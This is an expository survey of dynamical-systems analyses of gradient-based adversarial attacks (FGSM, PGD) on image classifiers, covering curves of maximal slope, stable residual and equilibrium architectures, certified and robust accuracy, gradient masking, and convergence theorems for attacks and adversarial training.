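# Dynamical-systems views of gradient-based adversarial attacks and classifier robustness

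## The attack, the network and the training as systems that change step by step

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Szegedy and colleagues reported such inputs for neural networks in 2013. Most research since then uses image classifiers, and much of it uses two small collections of labelled pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

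A dynamical system is a state together with a rule for how the state changes. The theory of these systems deals with where the state ends up and whether two states that start close together stay close. Adversarial robustness involves three such systems. An attack changes the image at each step, the network changes a representation of the image at each layer, and training changes the weights at each update.

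### The attack problem and its two standard methods

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for an image with $d$ pixel values, and $y$ for its correct label. The loss $\ell(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the label; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by changing $x$:

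$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the allowed images fill a box around $x$ with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. The loss is a stand-in for the attacker's actual goal, which is a wrong label.

The attack that needs the least computation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is easiest to understand for a linear score $w^\top x$ that the attacker wants to raise. The perturbation adds $w^\top \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Each term involves only one pixel, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately, with $\delta_i = +\varepsilon$ where $w_i$ is positive and $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$ where it is negative. The best perturbation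 is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, a corner of the box, which is why the attack uses the sign. The score rises by $\varepsilon m d$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight and $d$ is the number of pixels, so the gain grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The method is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error of a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

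A deep network's loss is not linear in $x$, but close to $x$ it is roughly $\ell + \nabla_x \ell^\top \delta$, and the same reasoning then gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

FGSM often works even when the network is not linear across the whole perturbation budget. Goodfellow and colleagues took its success as evidence that networks are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this assumption on piecewise-linear networks. It found that the original image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different linear pieces, and that the line between them crossed more boundaries than lines in random directions did. These crossings are a good reason to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

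Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ clips every pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.) The iteration usually starts at a random point of the box. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$ on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. With those settings a pixel that starts at its original value and always gets the same gradient sign reaches the face of the box in four steps, and the clipping holds it there.

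### Fixed points, cycles and stability

Gradient descent on a function $V$ repeats $x^{k+1} = x^k - h\nabla V(x^k)$ with step size $h$. As $h$ shrinks to zero, the steps approach a continuous path called the gradient flow, $\dot{x} = -\nabla V(x)$, where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of $x$ over time. An attack increases the loss, so its flow has the opposite sign. For $V(x) = x^2/2$ on the real line, the gradient flow is $\dot{x} = -x$, and the solution $x(t) = e^{-t}x_0$ approaches 0 from every starting point $x_0$.

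A fixed point, or equilibrium, is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, meaning $F(x^*) = x^*$ for an iteration $x^{k+1} = F(x^k)$, or a zero rate of change for a flow. In this example, the fixed point is 0. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) uses the same example to show the effect of a finite step size. One step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-h$, so the distance between two states never grows if and only if $0 \le h \le 2$. At $h = 2$, the state alternates between $x_0$ and $-x_0$. This is a limit cycle, a set of states that the iteration visits repeatedly, so that $x^{t+p} = x^t$ for some period $p > 1$. The flow from the same start converges to 0. An argument about the continuous path therefore carries over to the real iteration only when the steps are small enough. PGD's sign steps add another difficulty,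 because each step moves a pixel by $\alpha$ unless clipping intervenes, however flat the loss has become. A pixel half a step short of a peak can therefore jump back and forth across it indefinitely.

When a flow has several fixed points, the starting state can determine which one the flow approaches. The basin of attraction of a fixed point $x^*$ is the set of starting states that converge to it, $\{x_0 : x(t) \to x^*\}$, where $x(0) = x_0$. The flow $\dot{x} = x - x^3$ has fixed points at $-1$, $0$ and $1$. The basin of $1$ is all positive numbers, the basin of $-1$ is all negative numbers, and the basin of $0$ contains only $0$.

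Lyapunov stability describes what happens near one fixed point: for every distance $r > 0$ there is a distance $s > 0$ such that

$$\|x(0) - x^*\| < s \ \Rightarrow\ \|x(t) - x^*\| < r \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0.$$

If nearby states also converge to $x^*$, the point is asymptotically stable. The definition puts no lower limit on $s$, so a fixed point can be stable in this sense even if its basin is far smaller than the perturbation budget, in which case the stability does not help a defender.

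The Lipschitz constant is about pairs of points anywhere. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ of a map $\Phi$. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed exponential rate, which is a far stronger demand than stability at a point. A weaker, measured quantity is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the fastest-growing small difference grows over a fixed number of layers.

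Applied to the three systems, these words mean rather different things.

| System | What moves | What stays as it is | A fixed point is | Stability means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | The image | The weights and the label | An image that a step and the clipping leave unchanged | Nearby starts in the box lead to nearby final images |
| Network | The representation | The weights | A representation that a further pass through the same layer leaves unchanged | Nearby inputs keep nearby representations |
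| Training | The weights | The training images and labels | Weights at which the gradient of the training loss is zero | A small change to the weights stays small under further training |

Of the three systems, only the network has a stability that is a form of robustness. The result of a stable attack does not depend much on the random start, but it may well be a misclassified image. Stable training can still produce a fragile classifier, since the weights can settle where tiny changes to the input flip the prediction. Adversarial training couples the attack and the training. At each update, it perturbs the training images by attacking the network with its current weights, so the loss surface on which the weights descend depends on where the attack ends.

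Researchers have developed these views separately. Some study PGD as a gradient flow on the image, others measure how small differences grow through the layers, and a third group designs networks in which differences cannot grow or in which the representation settles at a chosen fixed point. A fourth group treats ordinary training as a flow and derives the resulting classifier's fragility from it. Their work overlaps in three disputes: whether iterative attacks settle at all, whether networks designed to be stable withstand strong attacks, and whether adversarial training ends at a robust classifier.

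### Layers as time steps

The link between networks and differential equations rests on the residual layer, which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

$$z_{j+1} = z_j + h\, f(z_j, \theta_j).$$

Here $z_j$ is the representation after $j$ layers and $f$ is a small network with weights $\theta_j$. In ordinary residual networks $h = 1$. The formula is also one step of the Euler method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving the differential equation $\dot{z} = f(z, \theta(t))$. Each step moves from the current state in the current direction for a time $h$. Researchers designed residual networks to make very deep networks trainable and, as Ehrhardt and colleagues note, did not have the Euler method in mind.

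Papers differ somewhat in whom they credit for the analogy. Weinan E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, discussed continuous dynamical systems as models for the functions that machine learning uses. *Diffusion Mechanism in Residual Neural Network* (2021) traces the analogy to that proposal, while *Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) begins its list of works on the subject with Liao and Poggio (2016).

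There is some evidence that trained networks fit the analogy. If a network approximates one differential equation over a fixed time, then doubling the number of layers halves $h$, and each layer's correction should shrink in proportion. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) compared networks of different depths and found that the average size of the correction fell roughly as one over the number of residual blocks. This evidence is modest, because any network whose corrections add up to a fixed total would show the same decline.

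Haber and Ruthotto (2017) brought the analogy into the robustness debate with *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, which connected sensitivity to adversarial attacks with instability of the underlying differential equation. They illustrated this with three small networks, each applying ten identical layers to points in the plane with step size $h = 0.1$. When the weight matrix had eigenvalues of 2, two points that began close together moved far apart. Eigenvalues of $-2$ drew all points towards the origin, and eigenvalues of $\pm i$ rotated the points while roughly preserving the distances between them. In the linear approximation near the origin, a difference along an eigenvector grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer in the first network, or about sixfold over ten layers. In the second network, it shrinks to about a tenth of its size over the same ten layers.

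The contracting network is stable, but a deep one is nearly useless as a classifier because it erases the differences between classes along with those an attacker introduces. Haber and Ruthotto therefore preferred rotating networks. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) likewise calls stable propagation necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation.

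Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, let the step size go to zero. In a neural ODE the input is the initial state $z(0)$, a network supplies the right-hand side of

$$\dot{z}(t) = f(z(t), t, \theta),$$

and the output is $z(T)$ at a fixed final time $T$, which a numerical solver computes. The solver chooses where to evaluate $f$, so the number of evaluations takes the place of depth and can differ from one input to the next. On MNIST the result was about as accurate as a residual network with nearly three times as many weights (0.42% error against 0.41%).

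A deep equilibrium model has no final time. Take the equation $\dot{z} = f(z, x) - z$, in which the input $x$ now appears as a constant. One Euler step with $h = 1$ gives $z_{n+1} = f(z_n, x)$, which is the same layer applied over and over with the input fed in each time. The model's output is the state at which this comes to rest,

$$z^* = f(z^*, x).$$

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) introduced the design for text in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, after observing that certain networks with the same weights in every layer tend towards a fixed point as depth increases. The simplest way to find $z^*$ is to iterate from $z_0 = 0$ until successive states differ by less than a tolerance (*Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, 2025), though in practice people usually use faster root-finding methods. Convergence is not guaranteed in general, but if $f(\cdot, x)$ is contractive, the iteration converges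 to $z^*$ from any starting state (*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, 2026).

The two designs put the input in different places, and this changes what stability can do for them. In a neural ODE the image is the starting state, so a system that forgets its start forgets the image. A deep equilibrium model can forget its start completely and lose nothing, because the image enters at every step. But then convergence from every start is no evidence of robustness. What counts is how far $z^*$ moves when $x$ moves, and stability of the iteration at a fixed $x$ does not settle that. An attacker can compute the effect on the loss from a formula that Bai and colleagues derived for training:

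$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z^*}\, J^{-1}\, \frac{\partial f(z^*, x)}{\partial x},$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f(z,x) - z$ with respect to $z$ at the fixed point. The formula is exact only at the true fixed point. If the solver stops early, the attacker's gradient is an approximation too.

### Robust accuracy, certified accuracy and gradient masking

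Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the share the classifier would label correctly under every perturbation within the budget, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. With its weights and the attack budget held fixed, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

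Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because it counts only images for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget causes an error. The simplest proof uses the Lipschitz constant $L$. Let the margin $m(x)$ be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If the input moves by less than $m(x)/(2L)$ in Euclidean distance, each score changes by less than half the margin, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound on $L$ for the whole network, but this bound is often much too large, so a low certified accuracy may reflect a loose bound as much as a fragile classifier. Accuracy figures for different norms are also not comparable. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 pixel values, a budget of 8/255 per pixel value permits a Euclidean change of up to about 1.74.

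Measured robust accuracy can also be much too high. Gradient masking is a defect in which a classifier's gradients fail to guide the attack to misclassified images, so the classifier looks robust when it isn't. Suppose a defender multiplies all the scores of a trained network by a very large number. The predictions stay the same, but the probability of the correct class now rounds to exactly 1 on most images. The computed gradient is then zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves the image. In dynamical terms, the scaling has made the original image a fixed point of the attack without removing any of the misclassified images nearby.

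Comparing attacks exposes many such cases. More steps should never leave accuracy much higher, and an attack through the classifier's own gradients should lower accuracy more than perturbations computed on a different network. The CIFAR-10 network passes this second check. Its accuracy was 64.2% against 7-step PGD perturbations computed on an independently trained copy, and 50.0% against the direct attack. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large budget, however, fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Arithmetic alone can expose other cases. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who had tested only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into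 the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess.

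## Iterative attacks as a gradient flow on the input

PGD with many very small steps closely follows a continuous curve. If that curve has a simple description, one can work out where it ends and how far from that end an attack with seven or twenty steps will land. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, identified the curve and proved that PGD, which they call iterative FGSM, approaches it as the steps shrink, provided the loss is smooth enough. The curve differs from the ordinary gradient flow, which slows down where the loss is flat, because PGD's sign steps do not slow down there.

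### An attack on two pixels

Take an image with only two pixels. The attacker may change each of them by at most 1, and the changes $d_1$ and $d_2$ produce the loss

$$\ell(d) = d_1 - (d_2 - 0.3)^2.$$

The attack starts at the unaltered image, $(0,0)$, where the gradient is $(1, 0.6)$. Both components are positive, so FGSM moves to the corner $(1,1)$, where the loss is 0.51. This overshoots, because the loss falls once $d_2$ passes 0.3. The highest loss in the box is 1, at $(1, 0.3)$.

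Suppose PGD takes four steps of 0.25, the same ratio of step size to budget that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. In the continuous version, both pixels move at speed 1 until $d_2$ reaches 0.3. Then $d_2$ stays at 0.3 while $d_1$ keeps moving.

| Time | PGD | Loss | Flow | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) | −0.09 | (0, 0) | −0.09 |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |
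| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.46 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | (0.75, 0.3) | 0.75 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.96 | (1, 0.3) | 1 |

PGD cannot stop at 0.3 with this step size, so $d_2$ steps past 0.3 and then stays within one step of it. With $n$ steps of size $\tau = 1/n$, the final loss is therefore at least $1 - \tau^2$, and the attack converges to the endpoint of the flow as $\tau$ shrinks.

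Writing down an equation for this flow takes some care. "Each pixel moves with the sign of its gradient" is ambiguous at $d_2 = 0.3$, where the second component of the gradient is zero. Just below, the sign is $+1$, and just above it is $-1$. Software usually returns 0 for the sign of zero, and in this example that happens to give the right motion. It fails if the ridge is tilted, as in

$$\ell(d) = d_1 - \big(d_2 - \tfrac12 d_1 - 0.15\big)^2.$$

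Both pixels again rise at speed 1 from $(0,0)$, and the curve reaches the ridge at $(0.3, 0.3)$. To stay on the ridge, $d_2$ must now rise at half the speed of $d_1$, but a sign can only be $-1$, $0$ or $1$. A curve that obeyed the sign rule exactly could not continue past this point.

A differential inclusion solves this problem by specifying a set of allowed velocities at each point instead of a single one. A pixel with a positive gradient must move at velocity $+1$, one with a negative gradient at $-1$, and one with zero gradient may have any velocity from $-1$ to $1$. On the tilted ridge, this permits the velocity of one half. In the original example, it permits every velocity from $-1$ to $1$ at $d_2 = 0.3$, but only zero can be sustained, because a curve that rose above 0.3 would immediately have to come back down at full speed.

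### Curves of maximal slope

Weigand and colleagues derive the inclusion from an older concept, the curve of maximal slope. Take two exponents $p$ and $q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. A path $u(t)$ is a $p$-curve of maximal slope for a loss that it should increase if

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\ell(u(t)) \ \ge\ \frac1p\,|u'(t)|^p + \frac1q\,|\nabla \ell(u(t))|^q .$$

The left side can never exceed $|u'|\,|\nabla\ell|$, the speed times the size of the gradient, and Young's inequality says that this product never exceeds the right side. The path can therefore satisfy the condition only with equality throughout, which means moving in the steepest direction with a speed that satisfies $|u'|^{p-1} = |\nabla \ell|$. For $p = 2$ the speed equals the size of the gradient, and the path is the ordinary gradient flow. As $p$ grows, the speed tends to 1 wherever the gradient is not zero. In the limit $p = \infty$ the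 condition becomes

$$|u'(t)| \le 1, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\ell(u(t)) \ \ge\ |\nabla \ell(u(t))| .$$

The path has a speed limit, and under that limit it raises the loss as fast as possible.

To match PGD, measure speed by the fastest-moving pixel. The matching size of the gradient is then the sum of the absolute values of its components, since that is the fastest rise available when every pixel moves at speed 1. In the first example the loss rises at a rate of 1.6 at the start and at a rate of 1 once $d_2$ has stopped. Weigand and colleagues proved that the condition is equivalent to

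$$u'(t) \in \arg\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le 1} \ \nabla\ell(u(t))^\top v ,$$

which is the inclusion described above, pixel by pixel.

These curves reach a stationary point of the loss in finite time. For the loss $-x^2/2$ and a start at 1, the curve of maximal slope is $1 - t$ until it reaches 0 at $t = 1$, where it stops. The ordinary gradient flow approaches 0 but never reaches it. Each pixel changes at a rate of at most 1, so none can reach the edge of the budget before $t = \varepsilon$.

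FGSM is a single Euler step of size $\varepsilon$ for this inclusion. Changing the norm used to measure speed gives other attacks. The Euclidean norm gives the normalised gradient step, $\tau\,\nabla\ell/\|\nabla\ell\|_2$, while the $\ell_1$ norm, which sums the absolute pixel changes, gives a step that changes only the pixels with the largest gradient magnitude.

In the limit $p = \infty$, the curve may not be unique. Weigand and colleagues give the example of a loss that depends on only one of two pixels, so the other can move freely. This doesn't hurt the attacker, but non-uniqueness can in other cases. For example, take $\ell(d) = d_1 + d_2^2$ with a start at $(0,0)$ and a budget of 1. The second gradient component is zero at the start, so $(t, 0)$, $(t, t)$ and $(t, -t)$ all satisfy the inclusion. The first ends with a loss of 1 and the other two with a loss of 2. An ordinary gradient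 flow with the same loss has only one path from the origin, $(t, 0)$, which is worse for the attacker. PGD from exactly this start also keeps $d_2$ at zero, but a random start almost surely avoids the problem.

### What the convergence theorem proves

The central theorem fixes a total time $T$ and lets PGD take $n$ steps of size $\tau = T/n$. If the loss is differentiable and its gradient is Lipschitz continuous, there is a curve of maximal slope $u$ and a sequence of ever smaller step sizes along which

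$$\big\| x^{\lceil t/\tau \rceil} - u(t) \big\| \to 0 \quad \text{for every } t \in [0,T].$$

The proof compares PGD with a scheme that at each step finds the true maximum of the loss in a small box of radius $\tau$ around the current image. In the two-pixel example, this scheme reaches exactly $(1, 0.3)$ in four steps, because its second step stops at the ridge. Running it on a real network would take too much computation. PGD instead maximizes the linear approximation of the loss over the same box, which a sign step does exactly.

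The linear approximation is off by at most $\tfrac12 L\tau^2$ within such a box, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. There are $T/\tau$ steps, so the accumulated error is of order $LT\tau$, which goes to zero as $\tau$ does. All the paths have speed at most 1 and stay within a distance $T$ of the start. A standard compactness argument then gives a convergent sequence of paths, and its limit satisfies the defining inequality.

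The theorem holds only "up to subsequences" because compactness guarantees that the attack converges along some sequence of step sizes, but another sequence could lead to a different curve. If the curve from a given start is unique, as it is in the first two-pixel example, every sequence of shrinking steps converges to it. Weigand and colleagues leave the general case open and do not expect full convergence for sign steps.

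The theorem also gives no rate, and $L$ can be large. $L$ measures the sum of the changes in the gradient relative to the largest change in a pixel, so it can grow with the size of the image. For the loss $-\tfrac12\|x\|_2^2$, it equals the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 on CIFAR-10. The theorem covers a fixed time as the step size goes to zero, so PGD may still cycle when it takes more and more steps of a fixed size.

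### Clipping to the budget

Projection onto the budget complicates the analysis, so the first version of the theorem avoids it by starting the attack at the original image and stopping at $T = \varepsilon$. The perturbation then stays within the budget, and the projection never acts. This version holds for every norm, as long as the steps and the budget use the same one.

PGD usually runs for longer, however, so Weigand and colleagues add a term that gives every image outside the budget an infinite penalty. They then have to show that taking a sign step and clipping gives the same result as maximising the linear approximation over all images in both the step box and the budget box. This is true for boxes because each pixel moves independently, either by $\tau$ in the direction that increases the linear approximation or until it reaches the face of the budget box. The theorem then holds for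 any $T$.

With a Euclidean budget, the two procedures differ. Suppose the budget is the unit disc, the current point is $(1,0)$ and the gradient points along $(1,1)$. Taking a short step of length $\tau$ and then projecting moves the point about $0.71\tau$ along the circle. Maximising directly over the overlap of the budget disc and the disc of radius $\tau$ around the current point moves it about $\tau$. The projected attack moves in the right direction here, but more slowly, and it no longer follows a curve of maximal slope in the sense of the theorem. Weigand and colleagues therefore restrict their result to the box.

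The added term also determines where the curve can come to rest. At a resting point, each pixel either has zero gradient or is on a face of the box with its gradient pointing outwards. These are the first-order conditions for a constrained maximum. Any local maximum satisfies them, and a saddle point can too, so a resting point may not have the highest loss in the box.

### Smooth losses and ReLU networks

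Cross-entropy with the usual softmax output has the required smoothness, and so do networks with sigmoid or GeLU activations, the latter being a smooth variant of ReLU. ReLU itself, $\max(0,z)$, does not, because its slope jumps at zero. The smoothness requirement therefore excludes a large share of the image classifiers on which researchers have tested PGD.

The exclusion matters because two losses that are almost equal everywhere can have very different flows. For example, a sign attack on the loss $x_2 + \max(x_1, 0.1)$ can start at the origin with a budget of 1. The loss does not depend on $x_1$ while $x_1$ is below 0.1, so the attack changes only $x_2$ and ends at $(0,1)$, where the loss is 1.1. The loss at the corner $(1,1)$ is 2. If the kink is replaced with a slightly rounded version whose slope is positive everywhere, the attack reaches that corner, because the sign of even a tiny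 positive slope is $+1$ and $x_1$ moves at full speed. An analysis of a smoothed network therefore does not automatically carry over to the ReLU network it approximates.

Weigand and colleagues also ran a small numerical check with two networks, one using ReLU and one using GeLU, trained on 1,000 points in the plane that form two interlocking half-moons. From 50 starting points for each step size, they ran both PGD and the scheme that looks for the true maximum in each small box, using a swarm of 30 particles for that search. As the steps shrank, the average largest distance between the two paths went to zero for both networks, at a higher order for GeLU. They suspect that the lower order for ReLU reflects a problem with the comparison scheme, which can jump across a kink that the flow itself does not cross. The exact flow was not available, so the check measures how close two approximations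 are to each other. Because the inputs are two-dimensional, the results do not show how small the steps would have to be for a photograph.

### Attacking a whole distribution

Adversarial training needs perturbed versions of many images, and the theory extends to this case. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of images and labels. An attacker who maximises the loss on each image separately achieves the same average loss as one who may replace $\mu$ by any distribution $\tilde\mu$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it:

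$$\int \max_{\|\tilde x - x\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(\tilde x, y)\, d\mu(x,y) \;=\; \max_{D(\mu,\tilde\mu)\le\varepsilon} \int \ell(x,y)\, d\tilde\mu(x,y).$$

The distance $D$ is the furthest any image moves when $\mu$ is rearranged into $\tilde\mu$ in the way that keeps this maximum as small as possible, and it is infinite if a label has to change. If $D$ measured the average movement instead, the attacker could move images that are hard to misclassify by less than $\varepsilon$ and images that are easy to misclassify by more, and the equality would fail.

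Curves of maximal slope can also be defined in the space of distributions with this distance. Weigand and colleagues proved that a moving distribution follows such a curve up to time $\varepsilon$ if and only if almost every image in it follows its own curve of maximal slope. Coordinating the attack across images therefore gains nothing. The result is useful mainly to theorists, who can now treat the inner maximization in adversarial training as one flow. This flow stays within the budget by stopping at time $\varepsilon$. The corresponding result for a flow that continues along the edge of the budget is still a conjecture.

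### An ideal attack and its assumptions

Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack and Convergence of Adversarial Training*, make a bolder claim about the end point. They construct a continuous dynamical system whose limit, according to their main theorem on attacks, is the best perturbation in the budget. Their system starts from the ordinary gradient flow and projects it:

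$$\dot x = P(x)\,\nabla \ell(x).$$

$P$ leaves the gradient unchanged inside the budget. On the boundary, it removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary, so the image moves along it. The motion stops where the gradient is zero or perpendicular to the boundary. If the budget is a box, $P$ stops changing each pixel that has reached its limit.

Taken literally, this is too strict. A pixel on its face stays there even if the movement of other pixels later turns its gradient inwards. For the loss $-d_2$ and a start at $d_2 = 1$, the equation keeps the image at the worst point available to the attacker. PGD would move away at once, and so would the curve of Weigand and colleagues, which drops only the outward part of the gradient.

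The flow can also stop at a saddle point, which is not a maximum. To prevent this, Haldar and Song add a small push near each saddle, in the direction in which the loss curves upwards most strongly. This moves the resting point but does not remove it. For $\ell = (x^2 - y^2)/2$, which has a saddle at the origin, a push of radius 0.5 changes the motion along the $x$-axis from $\dot x = x$ to roughly $\dot x = x + 0.018$ near the origin, which has a resting point at $x \approx -0.018$. Only a measure-zero set of starting points leads there, as with the original saddle, so a random start is enough to avoid the saddle without the push. Haldar and Song also mention noise, which they suggest PGD gets from the random choice of image batches, but the gradient with respect to one image normally does not depend on the other images in the batch.

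The theorem itself assumes that the loss is twice differentiable almost everywhere and that its critical points are finite in number, non-degenerate and at least one budget apart. (Non-degenerate means that the loss curves up or down in every direction.) These conditions do not make the limit the best attack. Let the image be a single number with a start at 0 and a budget of 1, and let the loss have the derivative

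$$\ell'(d) = -(d+1)(d-0.1)(d-2).$$

The loss has maxima at $d = -1$ and $d = 2$ and a minimum at $d = 0.1$, so it meets the conditions. The flow starts at $d = 0$ and decreases $d$ to $-1$, where the loss is about 0.53 higher than at the start. At $d = 1$, the loss is about 0.87 higher than at the start. The proof uses first- and second-order optimality conditions, which can certify only a local maximum.

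The non-degeneracy condition is also too strict for ReLU networks, because it excludes every critical point inside a linear piece of the network. Within a piece, the loss depends on the image only through the class scores, so with ten classes it can curve in at most nine directions out of 3,072, which makes any critical point there degenerate.

The gradient-flow view still describes how the attack depends on the image. The basins of attraction divide the space of images into regions. Within a region the perturbation varies smoothly with the image, but it may jump at the border between two regions. In the one-dimensional example, it jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ as the image passes 0.1. Haldar and Song use this to argue that, except on a small set of images near the borders, a second neural network can learn to produce the attack without computing gradients for each new image.

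They then treat adversarial training as a game between the two networks. They prove that with $n$ training examples, the adversarial loss of the trained classifier exceeds the best achievable loss by less than the order of $n^{-2/(2+r)}$, where $r$ is larger than the ratio of the data's intrinsic dimension to the smoothness of the functions involved. If the dimension is 20 and the smoothness is 2, then $r$ is just above 10, and halving this bound takes at least 64 times as much data. This is convergence as the number of examples grows. The theorem assumes that the game has already been solved almost exactly, and does not establish whether gradient steps on the weights reach such a solution.

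One of its assumptions is also hard to accept, namely that moving a small amount $s$ away from the best attack reduces the expected loss by at most a multiple of $s^2$. This is plausible if the best attack lies inside the budget, where the gradient is zero. But if the best attack is on the boundary and the gradient points outwards, moving inwards by $s$ reduces the expected loss by an amount proportional to $s$, which is far more than $s^2$ when $s$ is small. A linear classifier, for which FGSM is the exact solution, violates the assumption in this way.

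### Wide networks with random weights

For actual PGD steps on an actual network, Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved a convergence result without assuming a convenient loss surface. They derived the shape of the surface from the network, at the price of considering a very simple one:

$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^m a_r \log\!\big(1 + e^{w_r^\top x}\big).$$

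The network has two layers, a smooth activation and $m$ hidden units. Its weights are random, as they are before training. The entries of $w_r$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$, and each $a_r$ is $\pm 1/\sqrt m$ with equal probability. The loss is the squared error $(y - f)^2$. The perturbation is limited to a Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and PGD takes plain gradient steps with step size $\eta$, starting from a random point in the ball.

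The proof has two stages, one for the inside of the ball and one for its surface. Inside the ball, the gradient of the loss is $2(f-y)\nabla f$. Deng and colleagues assume that the error $|y-f|$ stays above a positive constant. $\nabla f$ is a sum of $m$ vectors of length about $1/\sqrt m$ with random signs, so its length is roughly constant and almost never close to zero. Each step therefore raises the loss by at least a multiple of $\eta$, and the attack cannot stop inside the ball. On the surface, they show that with high probability there are no saddle points, so PGD can settle only at local maxima. After at most order $\eta^{-2}$ steps, it reaches a point on the sphere within order $\sqrt\eta$ of a local maximum. If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, PGD converges to the maximum itself, and the squared distance can fall in proportion to one over the number of steps.

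This agrees with the common observation that PGD ends on the boundary of the perturbation ball for most images, but the theorem's quantitative guarantees are weak. The theorem requires $\eta < \varepsilon^2$, so at the largest permitted step the guaranteed distance $\sqrt\eta$ is about equal to the ball's radius. To guarantee a distance of a tenth of the radius when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem needs $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and, ignoring constants, up to $10^8$ steps. The width must be at least of order $d^{5/2}$, which for CIFAR-10 is about half a billion hidden units. These are worst-case guarantees and PGD surely does better, but they do not explain why seven steps are often enough.

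Deng and colleagues also asked whether the scale of the inputs matters when the budget is a fixed fraction of that scale. They found that a smaller scale makes the loss surface more regular, speeds up convergence from bad starting points and brings the local maxima closer together. The last effect may partly explain why Mądry and colleagues saw PGD reach very similar losses from many random starts.

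An attacker needs only a wrong label, not a local maximum, and on random networks a small perturbation is enough to change the label. If the image is scaled to Euclidean length $\sqrt d$, each $w_r^\top x$ is of order 1, and so is the output $f(x)$ once the activation is centred. By the argument above, the gradient also has length of order 1. A move of constant length against the gradient therefore changes the output by an amount comparable to the output itself and can flip its sign. Relative to the image, this move has size of order $1/\sqrt d$, or about 2% on CIFAR-10. It spreads over so many hidden units that each $w_r^\top x$ typically changes by only about $1/\sqrt d$. Hardly any unit moves to a different part of its activation curve, so the gradient stays almost constant and one step achieves about the same result as many small ones.

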